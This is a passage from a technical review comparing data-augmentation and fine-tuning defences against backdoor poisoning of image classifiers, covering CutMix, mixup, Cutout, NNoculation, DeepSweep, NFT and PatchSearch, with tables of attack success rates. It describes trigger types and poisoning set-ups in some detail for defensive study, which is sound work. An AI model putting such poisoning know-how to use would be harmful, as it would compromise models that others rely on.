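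The size of the loss fits this explanation closely. If a network classifies nine of ten equally common classes with 94% accuracy and gets the tenth entirely wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 94%, or 84.6%, close to the 85% that the two papers report. CutMix brings accuracy back to 94% by producing pieces of birds without the patch. Mixup produces no such pieces, and accuracy stays at 85%.

Most of the gain therefore comes from undoing the attack's damage, and a defender should not expect it on clean data. When only a tenth of the class is patched, the other 4,500 birds are enough to learn from, and CutMix adds about one point. If CutMix raises accuracy by several points and nearly all of the gain comes from one class, that class's training pictures are worth inspecting. This check will miss an attacker who poisons a smaller share of the class.

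### Why the two papers report different figures

With the whole class patched and CutMix applied, the attack still succeeded 36% of the time in the first paper and 14.1% in the second. The simplest explanation for the difference is the small number of runs. In each run, the network either learns to rely on the patch or mostly doesn't, and the result may depend on which two classes are involved, so one or two bad runs out of four can change the average a lot.

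The attacks may also have differed. In the 2021 experiments, the researchers placed a patch of random pixel values at a random position in each picture. The 2020 paper specifies neither the patch's contents nor its position. Under the CutMix rules above, a box covers a randomly placed point about 32% of the time and a point in the corner 12.5% of the time. If the 2020 patches sat in a fixed corner, CutMix would have hidden them less often.

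Without a defence, the attack that patched a tenth of the class succeeded 45.6% of the time in 2021, compared with 57% in 2020. This explains only part of the gap between the two years' results, because CutMix also cut the attack's success rate by 85% in 2021 and by only 60% in 2020. The 2021 figures are the better estimate for this attack because they come from five times as many runs and the patch is described more fully. Both sets of results rank the methods in the same order.

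### Networks trained without labels

The Rottweiler experiment showed that a network can learn a trigger even when the training data has no labels to connect the trigger to a class. The network learns to group similar pictures, so it groups any picture that has the patch with pictures of the kind of thing the attacker patched.

i-CutMix, the version of CutMix in that experiment, has no class labels to mix and instead splits the training target between the two photographs by area. Tejankar and colleagues compared it with PatchSearch, their own method for finding and removing poisoned pictures. They used the same photographs, ten target categories with a different trigger for each, and two kinds of network: ViT-B, a transformer, and the smaller ResNet-18. MoCo and BYOL in the table are methods of training without labels. The last four columns give attack success rates in per cent, averaged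 over the ten categories.

| Network and training method | Target category patched | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | Half | 34.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | All | 51.2 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2 | Half | 14.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | Half | 42.0 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

i-CutMix left between 14% and 18% of the attack's original success in every row, however strong the attack was to begin with. That is a steady reduction, but a network trained on clean data scores only about 0.5% on the same test, so a weakened backdoor remained. PatchSearch came much closer to that level.

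The ranking changes when the defences are judged by how often the network correctly classifies pictures with the trigger. In the first row of the table, the backdoored ViT-B got 46.9% of them right. PatchSearch raised this to 64.5% and i-CutMix to 72.2%. A network trained on clean data without i-CutMix got only 64.6% right, since the patch covers part of the picture. i-CutMix makes the network better at recognising partly covered objects and at classification in general, and these gains outweigh the few extra pictures that the network still assigns to the attacker's class. On clean pictures, i-CutMix raised accuracy by about five percentage points for the networks trained with MoCo and half a point for those trained with BYOL.

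In the Rottweiler experiment, pasting crops without weighting the training target by area lowered the attack's success rate further, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4%, which removed most of the benefit of i-CutMix. A defender who cares more about weakening the attack than about accuracy might still accept that.

PatchSearch takes more work than augmentation. It first trains a network on the poisoned data and sorts the photographs into 1,000 clusters. It then scores the most influential patch in each of a sample of photographs, using the pasting test described earlier. The 20 highest-scoring patches serve as examples for a separate classifier, which searches the whole training set for poisoned photographs. In the first setting in the table, this removed 1,567 photographs, including 98.8% of the poisoned ones, but about half of those removed were clean. The defender then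 trains the final network on the rest. Unlike augmentation, PatchSearch produces a list of suspicious photographs, which can help trace where the poison came from.

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses occlusion to find triggers. Its method, PoisonCAM, covers each picture with a window at up to 256 positions and checks whether the picture changes cluster. If covering one spot moves the picture to another cluster, that spot probably holds the trigger. When half of the pictures in the target category carried the trigger, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time without a defence, 4.8% with PatchSearch and 0.7% with PoisonCAM.

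That comparison may understate how well PatchSearch works. When Qian and colleagues ran its published code, only 5.4% of the images it removed were poisoned, compared with 48.3% in the original paper for the same type of network and poisoning rate. It removed about 12,800 images instead of 1,567. Either the method is sensitive to details of the first network it trains, or the two set-ups differed in some way.

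Qian and colleagues also tested i-CutMix, with Rottweilers as the only target. It gave better accuracy than PatchSearch while keeping the attack success rate low, and adding it to either search method improved the results. Two groups have therefore found that combining mixing with removal works better than using either alone.

### When the box carries the trigger

If a CutMix box encloses the trigger, it copies the whole trigger into another image, which may be clean. In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered this a particular danger of Attentive CutMix, which pastes the region the network responds to most strongly. In a network that has begun to learn a backdoor, that region is likely to be the trigger.

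Their alternative, AttentionMix, blends the region with the second picture instead of pasting it. The network's last layer of image features yields an attention map, which shows how strongly each part of the picture activates the network. The mask M marks every pixel whose attention is at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new picture is

`x' = (1 - M) * x_1 + M * (b_1 * x_1 + b_2 * x_2)`

where b_1 and b_2 add up to 1. To set them, the method takes w_1, the share of the first picture's attention that lies inside M, and w_2, the share of the second picture's attention that lies in the same area:

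`b_1 = w_1 / (w_1 + w_2),   b_2 = w_2 / (w_1 + w_2)`

`y' = (1 - w_1 * b_2) * y_1 + w_1 * b_2 * y_2`

The printed formula for w_1 divides the area of M by the total attention, so w_1 can exceed 1. Based on the formula for w_2, Zhu and colleagues seem to have intended the share given here. In their example, a cat's face blends with the same area of a dog picture, and the label becomes 0.61 cat and 0.39 dog. If the second picture shows only background in that area, w_2 is small and the cat stays mostly intact.

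A trigger in the masked region of the first picture appears at strength b_1. The target label keeps a weight of 1 − w_1 × b_2, which is never less than b_1. The faded trigger therefore still comes with at least a proportionate share of the target label, so the earlier objection to mixup also applies here.

It is also unclear whether copying the trigger does harm. A small box brings only a small share of the target label, so the copy can also expose the model to the real trigger. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), a defence for training with few labels, spreads triggers on purpose. Mixing leaves the trigger pattern intact, but once the pattern appears on images of every class, it no longer indicates a particular class. The Rottweiler result without area weighting fits this view.

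The tests in the 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues are inconclusive because they used every augmentation inside a larger defence called V&B. In V&B, one network, the Victim, learns to recognise suspicious pictures by how confidently it classifies them, and a second, the Beneficiary, trains mainly on the rest. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the *BadNets* patch succeeded 0.4% of the time with either CutMix or Attentive CutMix and 0.62% with AttentionMix, so any copied triggers did no visible damage. A faint overlay succeeded 4.62% of the time with Attentive CutMix, 1.07% with CutMix and 0.63% with AttentionMix.

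AttentionMix appeared to have its largest advantage against warping triggers and triggers that vary between images, with attack success rates of about 1% or less, compared with 53% for CutMix. But in both the mixup and CutMix rows of the published table, the two attacks have identical accuracy and success rates. One attack's figures were probably copied from the other's by mistake, so at least one of the comparisons is unreliable.

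A different test in the same paper gives better evidence that augmentation itself helps. When the Beneficiary trained on the filtered pictures without AttentionMix, the overlay still succeeded 76.7% of the time, because the filter had missed enough poisoned pictures to plant the backdoor. Adding AttentionMix reduced this to 1.42%. The success rate fell from 91% to 25% for the warp and from 93% to 50% for the changing triggers. Clean accuracy dropped by about one percentage point in each case.

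### The formal guarantee for mixup with noise

*DP-InstaHide* also gives a mathematical guarantee for mixup, but not for occlusion. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the result. If training averages k images at a time and adds random noise of scale σ to every pixel, the guarantee has strength ε, which is at most T/(kσ) for T mixed images. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. By an earlier theorem, an attacker who alters l examples can reduce their expected loss, a measure of how far the attack falls short of its goal, by a factor of at most e^(lε). Averaging more images strengthens the guarantee because each image contributes only 1/k of every pixel, which is easier for the noise to hide. CutMix copies the pixels in its box at full strength, so this argument doesn't apply to it, and without noise there is no guarantee. Borgnia and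 colleagues tested CutMix with noise, but only in experiments and against poisoning without a trigger. Even for mixup, the guarantee is too weak to be of much practical use. With four images per mixture, 50,000 training images and a noise scale of 16/255, the paper's exact formula gives an ε of about 211, so a single altered image could in theory reduce the attacker's expected loss by a factor of e^211. The paper notes that such defences tend to work much better in practice than the theory promises.

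### Comparison with current training-time defences

Two comparisons from 2026 show how much other defences have improved, but neither includes CutMix or Cutout on its own in its main tables. They cover augmentation through V&B. In their conference slides, Zhao and Wressnegger sort five earlier training-time defences by technique. All five split the training data into clean and suspicious parts, and only one uses data augmentation.

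Zhao and Wressnegger's defence, ABCS, measures how uncertain the network is about each training image over many epochs, keeps the images with the highest total uncertainty and trains a new network on those alone. Poisoned images tend to drop out because the network becomes sure of them quickly. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned, ABCS kept about 55% of the images, and almost none of those were poisoned. They report an average attack success rate of 1.84% over eight attacks, compared with 15.32% for Harvey, another recent defence, and 21.48% for V&B. Clean accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence.

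V&B's results varied widely around its average. It held six of the eight attacks below a 14% success rate, including the *BadNets* patch at 0.91%, but two subtle attacks that spread over the whole image succeeded 57% and 96% of the time. A strong augmentation inside the framework did not prevent these failures. In the other comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested eleven defences against ten attacks with a smaller network, and attacks on V&B averaged a 9.92% success rate on CIFAR-10. Their new method, which trains a simple side path to absorb the backdoor and then discards that path, kept most attacks near or below 1%.

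CutMix alone achieved 7.0% and 14.1%, which look weak beside these figures, though the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Augmentation also no longer stands out for its speed. On CIFAR-10, DBD, an older defence, took 12 times as long as ordinary training, but ABCS took only 0.97 times as long because its final network trains on so few images.

CutMix still improves accuracy when the data turns out to be clean. Many training-time defences discard good images in that case. In the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, V&B lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 84.4%, and ABL, which unlearns the images a network fits fastest, lowered it to 70.4%. ABCS did not lower accuracy in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on the same dataset. i-CutMix raised the accuracy of an unpoisoned ViT-B from 70.5% to 75.6%. Since most datasets presumably contain no backdoor, a defence that improves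 the model anyway is easy to justify.

*SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, criticises the field for relying on toy datasets, fixed triggers and attackers who don't adapt to the defence. All of the comparisons above used fixed triggers. The CutMix experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the rest of the description too, with one kind of 4×4 patch on 32×32 pictures. The same group did test an attacker who knows about the augmentation, but that attack poisoned the data without a trigger. The experiments without labels used larger photographs and ten triggers, all of them square patches.

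A defender with time for two training runs can combine the approaches by first searching the data with a network trained without mixing, then training the final network with CutMix, which can weaken the effect of any poisoned images the search missed. Tejankar and colleagues trained the network for PatchSearch without i-CutMix because the search finds poisoned images by their strong effect on the network, and i-CutMix suppresses that effect. ABCS and V&B depend on the network becoming confident about poisoned images sooner than about clean ones, a difference that mixing would probably blur.

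## Repairing a model that someone else trained

A defender who receives a finished model can cover or corrupt copies of the pictures in the repair set, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune the model on both the damaged and intact versions. The repair set contains no triggers, so the damage can help only by exposing the model to trigger-like patterns or by making it use more of each picture.

Fine-tuning on intact pictures can also weaken a backdoor, and so can a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more. Many published repairs combine fine-tuning, a high learning rate and occluded pictures. To show that the occlusion contributes, a study needs a control run with the same fine-tuning and learning rate but intact pictures, and few studies include one.

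### Retraining with random noise

Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *NNoculation*, set out a complete procedure. Their corruption replaces scattered pixels instead of a box, so it is like random erasing broken up into single pixels. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the suspect model's clean accuracy and decide how much of it to give up. The paper allows three percentage points.
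2. Copy each trusted picture, replace a random 10% of the copy's pixels with random values, and keep the correct label.
3. Fine-tune the suspect model on the intact and noisy pictures, starting at the learning rate of its original training.
4. Go back to the suspect model and repeat with more noise, up to 60% of the pixels, and with higher learning rates.
5. Discard every version that lost too much accuracy. Among the rest, keep those with the highest learning rate, and from these choose the one with the most noise.

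The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't use the attack success rate to choose a version. Instead, they choose the most heavily retrained version that still works, on the assumption that it has the weakest backdoor.

In the paper's example, the suspect model classifies German traffic signs, and its trigger is a photo filter called Gotham, applied to the whole picture. The model's accuracy was 91.34%, and a repaired version needed at least 88.34%. No version reached this at learning rates of 0.005 or 0.006. At 0.004, four times the original rate, the search selected the one version that did, which had been retrained on images with noise in 60% of their pixels and had an accuracy of 88.46%.

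In this search, raising the learning rate reduced accuracy far more than adding noise did. At the original rate of 0.001, every version was more accurate than the suspect model, even with 60% of the pixels replaced. At 0.004, accuracy ranged from 85.3% to 88.46% and did not fall steadily as the noise increased. The selected version passed by only 0.12 points, so a repeat of the search could easily have led to a different choice.

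In the paper, the pixel values of the noise come from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the 0-to-255 scale, with a stated variance of 51.2. That variance would make the noise almost uniform grey. It is more likely that 51.2 is the standard deviation, which would give a wide range of values. Anyone who copies the method should check which is meant.

The table shows the result of this first stage for the models with a single backdoor. All figures are percentages.

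| Pictures | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fixed pixel pattern | 95.9 | 0 | 97.8 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Red square with yellow triangle | 99.9 | 4.4 | 87.7 | 83.6 |
| Traffic signs | Post-it note | 99.8 | 13.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | Gotham filter | 90.1 | 3.3 | 95.1 | 93.3 |
| Faces | Sunglasses | 100 | 35.2 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
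| Faces | Lipstick | 91.5 | 32.3 | 97.2 | 94.0 |
| ImageNet | Red square | 100 | 43.5 | 71.9 | 69.1 |

The attack on digits moves each digit to the next class up, while the attacks in all the other rows each target one fixed label.

The sunglasses, lipstick and colour-filter triggers all became much weaker, even though noise looks like none of them. That is encouraging for carry-over, but the amount of protection varied widely with the model as well as the trigger. Veldanda and colleagues also built two face models that responded to lipstick, an eyebrow marking and sunglasses. In the model where all three triggers led to the same label, the repair reduced the success rate of the sunglasses to 0%, but lipstick still succeeded 36.5% of the time. In the model where each trigger had its own label, the rates were 13.6% for sunglasses and 30% for lipstick. Across models, the same sunglasses succeeded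 0%, 14% or 35% of the time after the same kind of repair.

Smaller repair sets made repairs to the face models less effective. The full set held nine pictures of each of 1,283 people, more than 11,500 in total. With a quarter of it, the sunglasses trigger still succeeded 87% of the time. The Post-it trigger, however, succeeded 13.4% of the time with the full set and 0% with half of it. A larger repair set shouldn't make a repair less effective, so differences of about ten points between single runs may be due to chance.

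The second stage begins once the model is in use. The defender runs the suspect model and the repaired one side by side and sets aside every input on which they disagree, because triggered pictures cause most of the disagreements. After collecting 200 such inputs, the defender trains a CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert one collection of pictures into the style of another. Here it learns to add the trigger to clean pictures, and the defender fine-tunes both models on the resulting pictures, with the correct labels. This reduced the ASR to between 0% and about 3% for every attack.

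Those results depend on an attacker who uses the trigger often. In the main tests, 20% of incoming pictures carried it, although anything above 4% was enough when the trigger was a pair of sunglasses. Some of the attacks succeed before the defender has collected enough of these pictures.

### Noise, learning rate or fine-tuning itself

In *NNoculation*, Veldanda and colleagues repeated the first stage for three of the attacks without the noise, without the raised learning rate, and without either. Most studies lack this control. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

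| Repair | Sunglasses | Lipstick | Post-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.1 | 89.9 | 98.3 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 75.3 | 74.5 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuning with noise | 71.7 | 24.3 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning with noise at a higher learning rate | 35.2 | 32.3 | 13.4 |

Plain fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoors. The attack success rate, averaged over the three attacks, was 62% with the higher learning rate alone, 45% with noise alone and 27% with both. Noise therefore has an effect of its own. Noise and the higher learning rate each lowered clean accuracy by roughly two points. Against the lipstick attack, noise worked slightly better without the higher rate. These are single results for three models, so the finding that both changes help is more certain than their ranking.

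Other research suggests why the learning rate matters so much. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) reviews FT-SAM, a method whose inventors found that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the sizes of the weights. They suspect that training stays in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that small steps cannot improve, and that the backdoor survives there. Larger steps can move the model out of that minimum, but they also change the weights that clean pictures use, including any that the backdoor shares.

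The defender can also adjust the higher rate if the attacker prepares for the noise. An attacker can add the same kind of noise while planting the backdoor, so that the trigger still works in a model trained with it. Against such attackers, the first stage left the CIFAR-10 trigger at 25.5% instead of 4.4%, but it reduced the sunglasses trigger to 19.8%, lower than without this preparation.

### Cutout and mixup against six attacks

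The checkerboard result described earlier comes from an appendix to *Neural Attention Distillation*, where Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing six backdoors, mixup and Cutout with a 3×3 box. The CIFAR-10 repair set had 2,500 images.

The table adds two repairs from the main part of the paper. One is standard fine-tuning with crops, flips and a 9×9 Cutout box. The other is the paper's own method, NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model and then retrains the original so that its attention maps match the copy's. These maps show where in the picture the network responds. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, except in the last row.

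| Attack and trigger | No repair | Mixup | Cutout | Standard fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 3×3 checkerboard | 100 | 68.22 | 28.17 | 17.18 | 4.77 |
| Trojan, 3×3 square computed from the network | 100 | 96.20 | 50.22 | 71.76 | 19.63 |
| Blend, faint random noise over the whole picture | 99.97 | 99.11 | 15.30 | 36.60 | 4.04 |
| Clean-label, 3×3 grid | 99.21 | 93.77 | 73.33 | 75.08 | 9.18 |
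| SIG, faint wave-like stripes over the whole picture | 99.91 | 52.11 | 99.95 | 9.18 | 2.52 |
| Refool, a reflection | 95.16 | 8.76 | 91.86 | 14.38 | 3.18 |
| Average ASR | 99.04 | 69.69 | 59.80 | 37.36 | 7.22 |
| Average clean accuracy | 83.50 | 77.92 | 81.46 | 80.61 | 80.83 |

Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the altered pictures resemble the trigger. Some of the results fit this conclusion. Mixup lays a faint second photograph over the first, as the reflection trigger does, and it nearly removed the reflection backdoor. Cutout, which covers a small square of the picture, weakened the checkerboard backdoor but left the stripe and reflection backdoors almost unchanged.

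Resemblance between the trigger and the augmentation explains at most part of the table. The Blend attack's trigger covers the whole picture with faint noise and looks nothing like a small blank square, yet Cutout reduced the attack's success to 15%. Mixup, which also lays one faint image over another, had no effect on it.

Standard fine-tuning did better than Cutout on average, mostly because it removed the stripe and reflection triggers. It used a larger box than Cutout, along with crops and flips, and ran until the model stopped improving rather than for the paper's usual ten epochs. The learning rate also started at 0.1, which is high for fine-tuning. Because there was no run on unaltered images, these results show only that a 3×3 box is a poor general repair.

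Li and colleagues also moved a black-and-white square from the corner to the centre of the picture. Standard fine-tuning then left its success rate at 90.8%, compared with 17.2% for the checkerboard in the corner. This fits the earlier guess that the black edges left by cropping accidentally imitated the checkerboard, since cropping leaves black edges only along the border. But the guess doesn't explain why the success rate of dimmer central squares fell to between 8% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest instead that what the model learned about the centre is harder to overwrite with clean pictures.

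NAD did not achieve its much lower attack success rates on every model either. When Veldanda and colleagues tried it on their own models, the lipstick trigger still succeeded 75.7% of the time in one face model, and the two-shape CIFAR-10 trigger succeeded 99% of the time.

### Searching through 71 augmentations

In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for the best augmentations instead of choosing one in advance. They collected 71 ways of altering a picture and eight backdoored models, and used three of the models for the search. They applied each alteration to test pictures, without retraining the models, and kept the alterations that left clean accuracy above 70% for all three. They then ranked these by how far they lowered the ASR and took the top six.

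The six functions were a lens-like distortion, three versions of a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood), random shrinking with padding, and a random mix of shifting, rotating and scaling. None of them covers part of the picture, although the collection included functions that drop pixels.

This ranking is weaker evidence against occlusion than it looks. It favours alterations that spoil the trigger in a test picture, and a random box usually misses a small trigger in the corner. A distortion or a filter changes the whole picture, so it always affects the trigger. An augmentation that fails this test could still help teach the model to disregard patches.

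The defender applies all six alterations to 10,000 clean pictures and fine-tunes the suspect model on them for five epochs. When the model is in use, the defender also applies three of the six to every incoming picture before the model classifies it. Over all eight models, the average ASR fell from 95.4% to 5.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 83.1%, a larger loss than in most of the repairs above.

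The defence needed both of its halves, fine-tuning the model and altering the incoming pictures. With fine-tuning alone, a nearly invisible trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 18% under the full defence, and a coloured square on photographs of celebrities succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 1.5%. Altering the pictures without fine-tuning cut clean accuracy on the celebrity photographs from 96% to 40%, because the model had never been trained on pictures distorted like that.

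Qiu and colleagues separate the effect of retraining from that of altering incoming pictures, but they don't separate augmentation from fine-tuning, since every fine-tuning run of their own method used altered pictures. Their repair set of 10,000 pictures was also very large. It was equal in size to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and about 90% of the 11,070 celebrity photographs used for training, and a defender with 90% of the original training data could train a new model instead. Li and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning worked much better with 20% of the clean data than with 5%, so some of the improvement Qiu and colleagues saw probably came from the number of clean pictures.

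The success rates of the other five attacks, which the search did not use, fell to between 1.5% and 4.5%. These attacks included different triggers of the same kinds, such as a watermark on CIFAR-10 after the search had used a watermark on images of celebrities. The result shows that the chosen alterations also work on other triggers of those kinds. Qiu and colleagues say the defence does not cover triggers with a meaning of their own, such as a special pair of glasses.

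### Mixup with adjustable neurons

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, use mixup in a repair called NFT that leaves the model's weights as they are. It gives each neuron a mask, a single number that multiplies all the weights feeding into that neuron. Every mask starts at 1, and fine-tuning can lower it but not raise it above 1. Training looks for the masks that minimise

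`mixup loss + c * (sum of |1 - m| over all masks m)`

The second term discourages changes that don't reduce the mixup loss, and its strength c shrinks as the repair set grows. Each mask also has a lower limit that falls from layer to layer, so later layers can change more than early ones. Adjusting so few numbers makes the model less likely to overfit a tiny repair set.

Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, NFT with 500 clean pictures lowered the ASR by an average of 95.6 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The most resistant attack, whose trigger combines features from existing pictures, still succeeded 21.6% of the time. NFT took 28 seconds on average, compared with 92 to 118 seconds for five competing repairs. Even when the ASR was low, the repaired model could still mislabel pictures containing the trigger. The stripe trigger succeeded only 0.12% of the time, but the model labelled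 just 55% of the striped pictures correctly.

Karim and colleagues also offer a proof that mixup can replace the search for the trigger. For a simplified two-class network and triggers below a certain size, they show that the mixup loss is always larger than the loss the model would have on triggered pictures with correct labels, so making the mixup loss small makes the other loss small as well.

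One step of the proof assumes that the network responds no more strongly to the trigger than to the picture itself, on the grounds that this is the goal of the repair. A model with a working backdoor violates that assumption, so the proof doesn't show that mixup will remove a strong backdoor. The support for the method comes from its experiments.

Experiments by Karim and colleagues suggest that mixup accounts for only a small part of the effect. When they removed mixup and kept the masks, the attack success rate was about six points higher, in tests with three attacks and repair sets of 10 or 100 pictures. Clean accuracy was slightly better without mixup.

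Their supplement also reports results for fine-tuning all the weights on 500 pictures without masks. This left an average ASR of 6.0% across nine attacks, compared with 2.7% for NFT. NFT's result against the stripe trigger stayed between 0.12% and 0.18% as the learning rate rose fiftyfold. That is an easy test, though, because almost every version of the method removed the stripes.

### Opposite results from the same augmentations

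Karim and colleagues also replaced mixup with other augmentations. Three of their attacks closely match those of Li and colleagues, but the two studies report sharply different attack success rates after the repair.

| Attack | Cutout, Li and colleagues | Cutout, Karim and colleagues | Mixup, Li and colleagues | Mixup, Karim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 28.17 | 5.33 | 68.22 | 1.74 |
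| Blend | 15.30 | 100 | 99.11 | 0.31 |
| SIG | 99.95 | 5.34 | 52.11 | 0.12 |

Cutout removed most of the Blend backdoor in one study but had no effect on it in the other. Mixup had no effect on it in the first study but removed it in the second. In the tests by Karim and colleagues, CutMix gave similar results to Cutout, with 7.4% for BadNets, 6.3% for SIG and 99.6% for Blend.

Resemblance between the augmentation and the trigger cannot explain this, because it is the same in both studies. However, Li and colleagues adjusted all the weights of a small network on 2,500 pictures, while Karim and colleagues adjusted only the masks of a larger one on 500. In the second study, fine-tuning all the weights brought Blend down to 4.8%, while adjusting only the masks with Cutout left it at 100%. Which parts of the network are adjusted seems to matter at least as much as the type of occlusion.

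The effect of fine-tuning alone varies just as widely. Afterwards, about 98% of attacks using sunglasses and Post-its as triggers still succeeded, compared with an average of only 6% in the nine tests by Karim and colleagues. The models, triggers, repair sets and training times all differed, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time. To measure what occlusion adds, a defender therefore has to compare it with plain fine-tuning on the same model and repair set, rather than with a figure from another study.

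### Beside current repair methods

Dunnett and colleagues carried out the largest recent comparison of repairs, with 122,236 experiments. They tested 16 methods against eight attacks on three datasets and four kinds of network, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. The repair sets held 2, 10 or 100 pictures per class, and they drew each size at random ten times. Many methods gave some protection, but their performance varied considerably between settings, and most of the newer ones were not much better overall than two early methods.

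Plain fine-tuning and NAD were among the 16, but NNoculation, DeepSweep and NFT were not, so the benchmark doesn't rank repairs based on augmentation. It does show that the earlier tests were easier. DeepSweep used 1,000 pictures per class on CIFAR-10, ten times the largest repair set in the benchmark. Most of the results above also come from a single repair set, so they give little indication of how a repair would do with different pictures. Dunnett and colleagues point out a related weakness in NAD, which copies its attention maps from a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor, it is unclear what the copying can achieve.

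The closest comparison between augmentation and current methods comes from the NFT supplement, where Karim and colleagues added strong augmentation such as mixup to two other repairs, RNP and FT-SAM. RNP removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. FT-SAM fine-tunes the weights while testing how small harmful changes to them affect the model. Over four attacks, augmentation lowered RNP's average ASR from 9.0% to 4.7%, but clean accuracy fell by about four points. FT-SAM's average ASR fell from 3.7% to 3.1%, and its clean accuracy fell by about one point.

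Newer methods try to work out the trigger's effect inside the network instead of imitating the trigger in the picture. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) study the layer just before the final classification. For each class, they calculate the smallest change in that layer that would move every clean picture into the class. A backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach, so they identify the target by its unusually small change. They then fine-tune the model to keep its correct answers when they add that change. They report stronger backdoor removal than existing methods on three datasets, with high clean accuracy.

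Their method relies on the backdoor leaving one class unusually easy to reach. An attack that moves every class to the next, like the one on the handwritten digits, may not do that. The method doesn't depend on whether the trigger looks like a grey box, noise or a piece of another photograph, which is the main uncertainty with occlusion. Noise and Cutout don't require a guess about the target class, and they are simple enough to add to any fine-tuning run, so a defender can test them on the model at hand against a run with intact pictures.

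## Choosing what fills the patch: blank, noise, picture content or an invented trigger

A defender who covers part of an image also has to decide what to put there. When the labels stay the same, training on patched images looks for weights that minimise

`average of L(f(x with patch p), y) over images x and patches p from Q`

where L is the loss and Q is the range of patches the defender uses. A low average means that the network copes with typical patches from Q. It guarantees nothing about a patch outside Q, so protection there depends on how the network happens to generalise. Choosing a fill amounts to choosing Q.

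### What a network learns from each fill

Blank boxes give a narrow Q because only their size and position vary. The network learns to classify pictures with a part missing and to ignore patches of one colour, so the triggers most similar to these patches are plain squares. In the repairs by Li and colleagues, Cutout reduced clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

Random noise patterns vary enormously, but they all have abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. A network can learn to ignore that texture without learning anything about stickers or logos. This fill most resembles noise triggers, followed perhaps by checkerboards. The loss in accuracy depends on how much of the picture the noise covers.

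Crops of other images contain edges, textures and parts of objects, much as a sticker or a logo does. With CutMix labels, the network learns to give each crop influence in proportion to its area, rather than to ignore it entirely.

A defender can also invent a trigger, put it on clean images and keep the correct labels. The trigger may be a guess, such as a set of stripes, or a pattern computed from the suspect model. An invented trigger gives the narrowest Q, but it can match the attacker's trigger far better than a random patch does. A small pattern hides little of the picture, so any loss of accuracy should come mostly from the retraining.

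### Noise and picture crops compared

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, came closest to comparing fills directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a 4×4 trigger to the lower right corner of 2,500 correctly labelled images of the target class, 5% of the training set. One trigger was noise, with each colour channel of each pixel randomly set to 0 or 255. The other was a Firefox logo of the same size. The table shows percentages averaged over 20 runs.

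| Fill used in training | ASR, noise trigger | ASR, logo trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 79.7 | 91.7 |
| Noise, sides of 3 to 12 pixels | 29.8 | 66.1 | 91.9 |
| Noise, sides of 8 to 28 pixels | 33.9 | 54.5 | 89.0 |
| Patch optimised during training | 62.7 | 79.9 | 91.9 |
| Crop of another image, 16×16 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 91.3 |

Small noise patches cut the noise trigger's success by 57% but the logo trigger's by only 17%. Crops cut them by 63% and 68% respectively. Relative reductions are the fairer comparison because triggers differ in strength even without a defence. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a 2020 benchmark, swapped the patch images of two attacks and found that the choice of image could change their success significantly.

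The noise trigger had 48 random values, which allows about 280 trillion patterns, so the defender almost certainly never drew the attacker's pattern. The network must have learned to ignore noise patches in general. This hardly extended to the logo, where the 14-point drop is only about twice its standard error and may be partly due to chance. Against the noise trigger, the difference between noise patches and crops is too small to rank them.

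The crops differed from the noise in more than their content. They covered 256 pixels, compared with an average of about 56 for the small noise patches. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since the large noise patches averaged about 324 pixels and still left the logo at 54.5%. Unlike the noise patches, the crops also came with mixed labels, and some could carry the attacker's real trigger onto images of other classes.

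Geiping and colleagues note that a uniformly grey patch would turn their method into Cutout, but they did not include one in this comparison. Tejankar and colleagues tried all three fills in the Rottweiler experiment, where only crops had much effect. Neither group trained networks with blank, noise and picture fills and then tested each network on noise, content and unrelated triggers. No published study seems to have done this, so the other evidence on fills is indirect.

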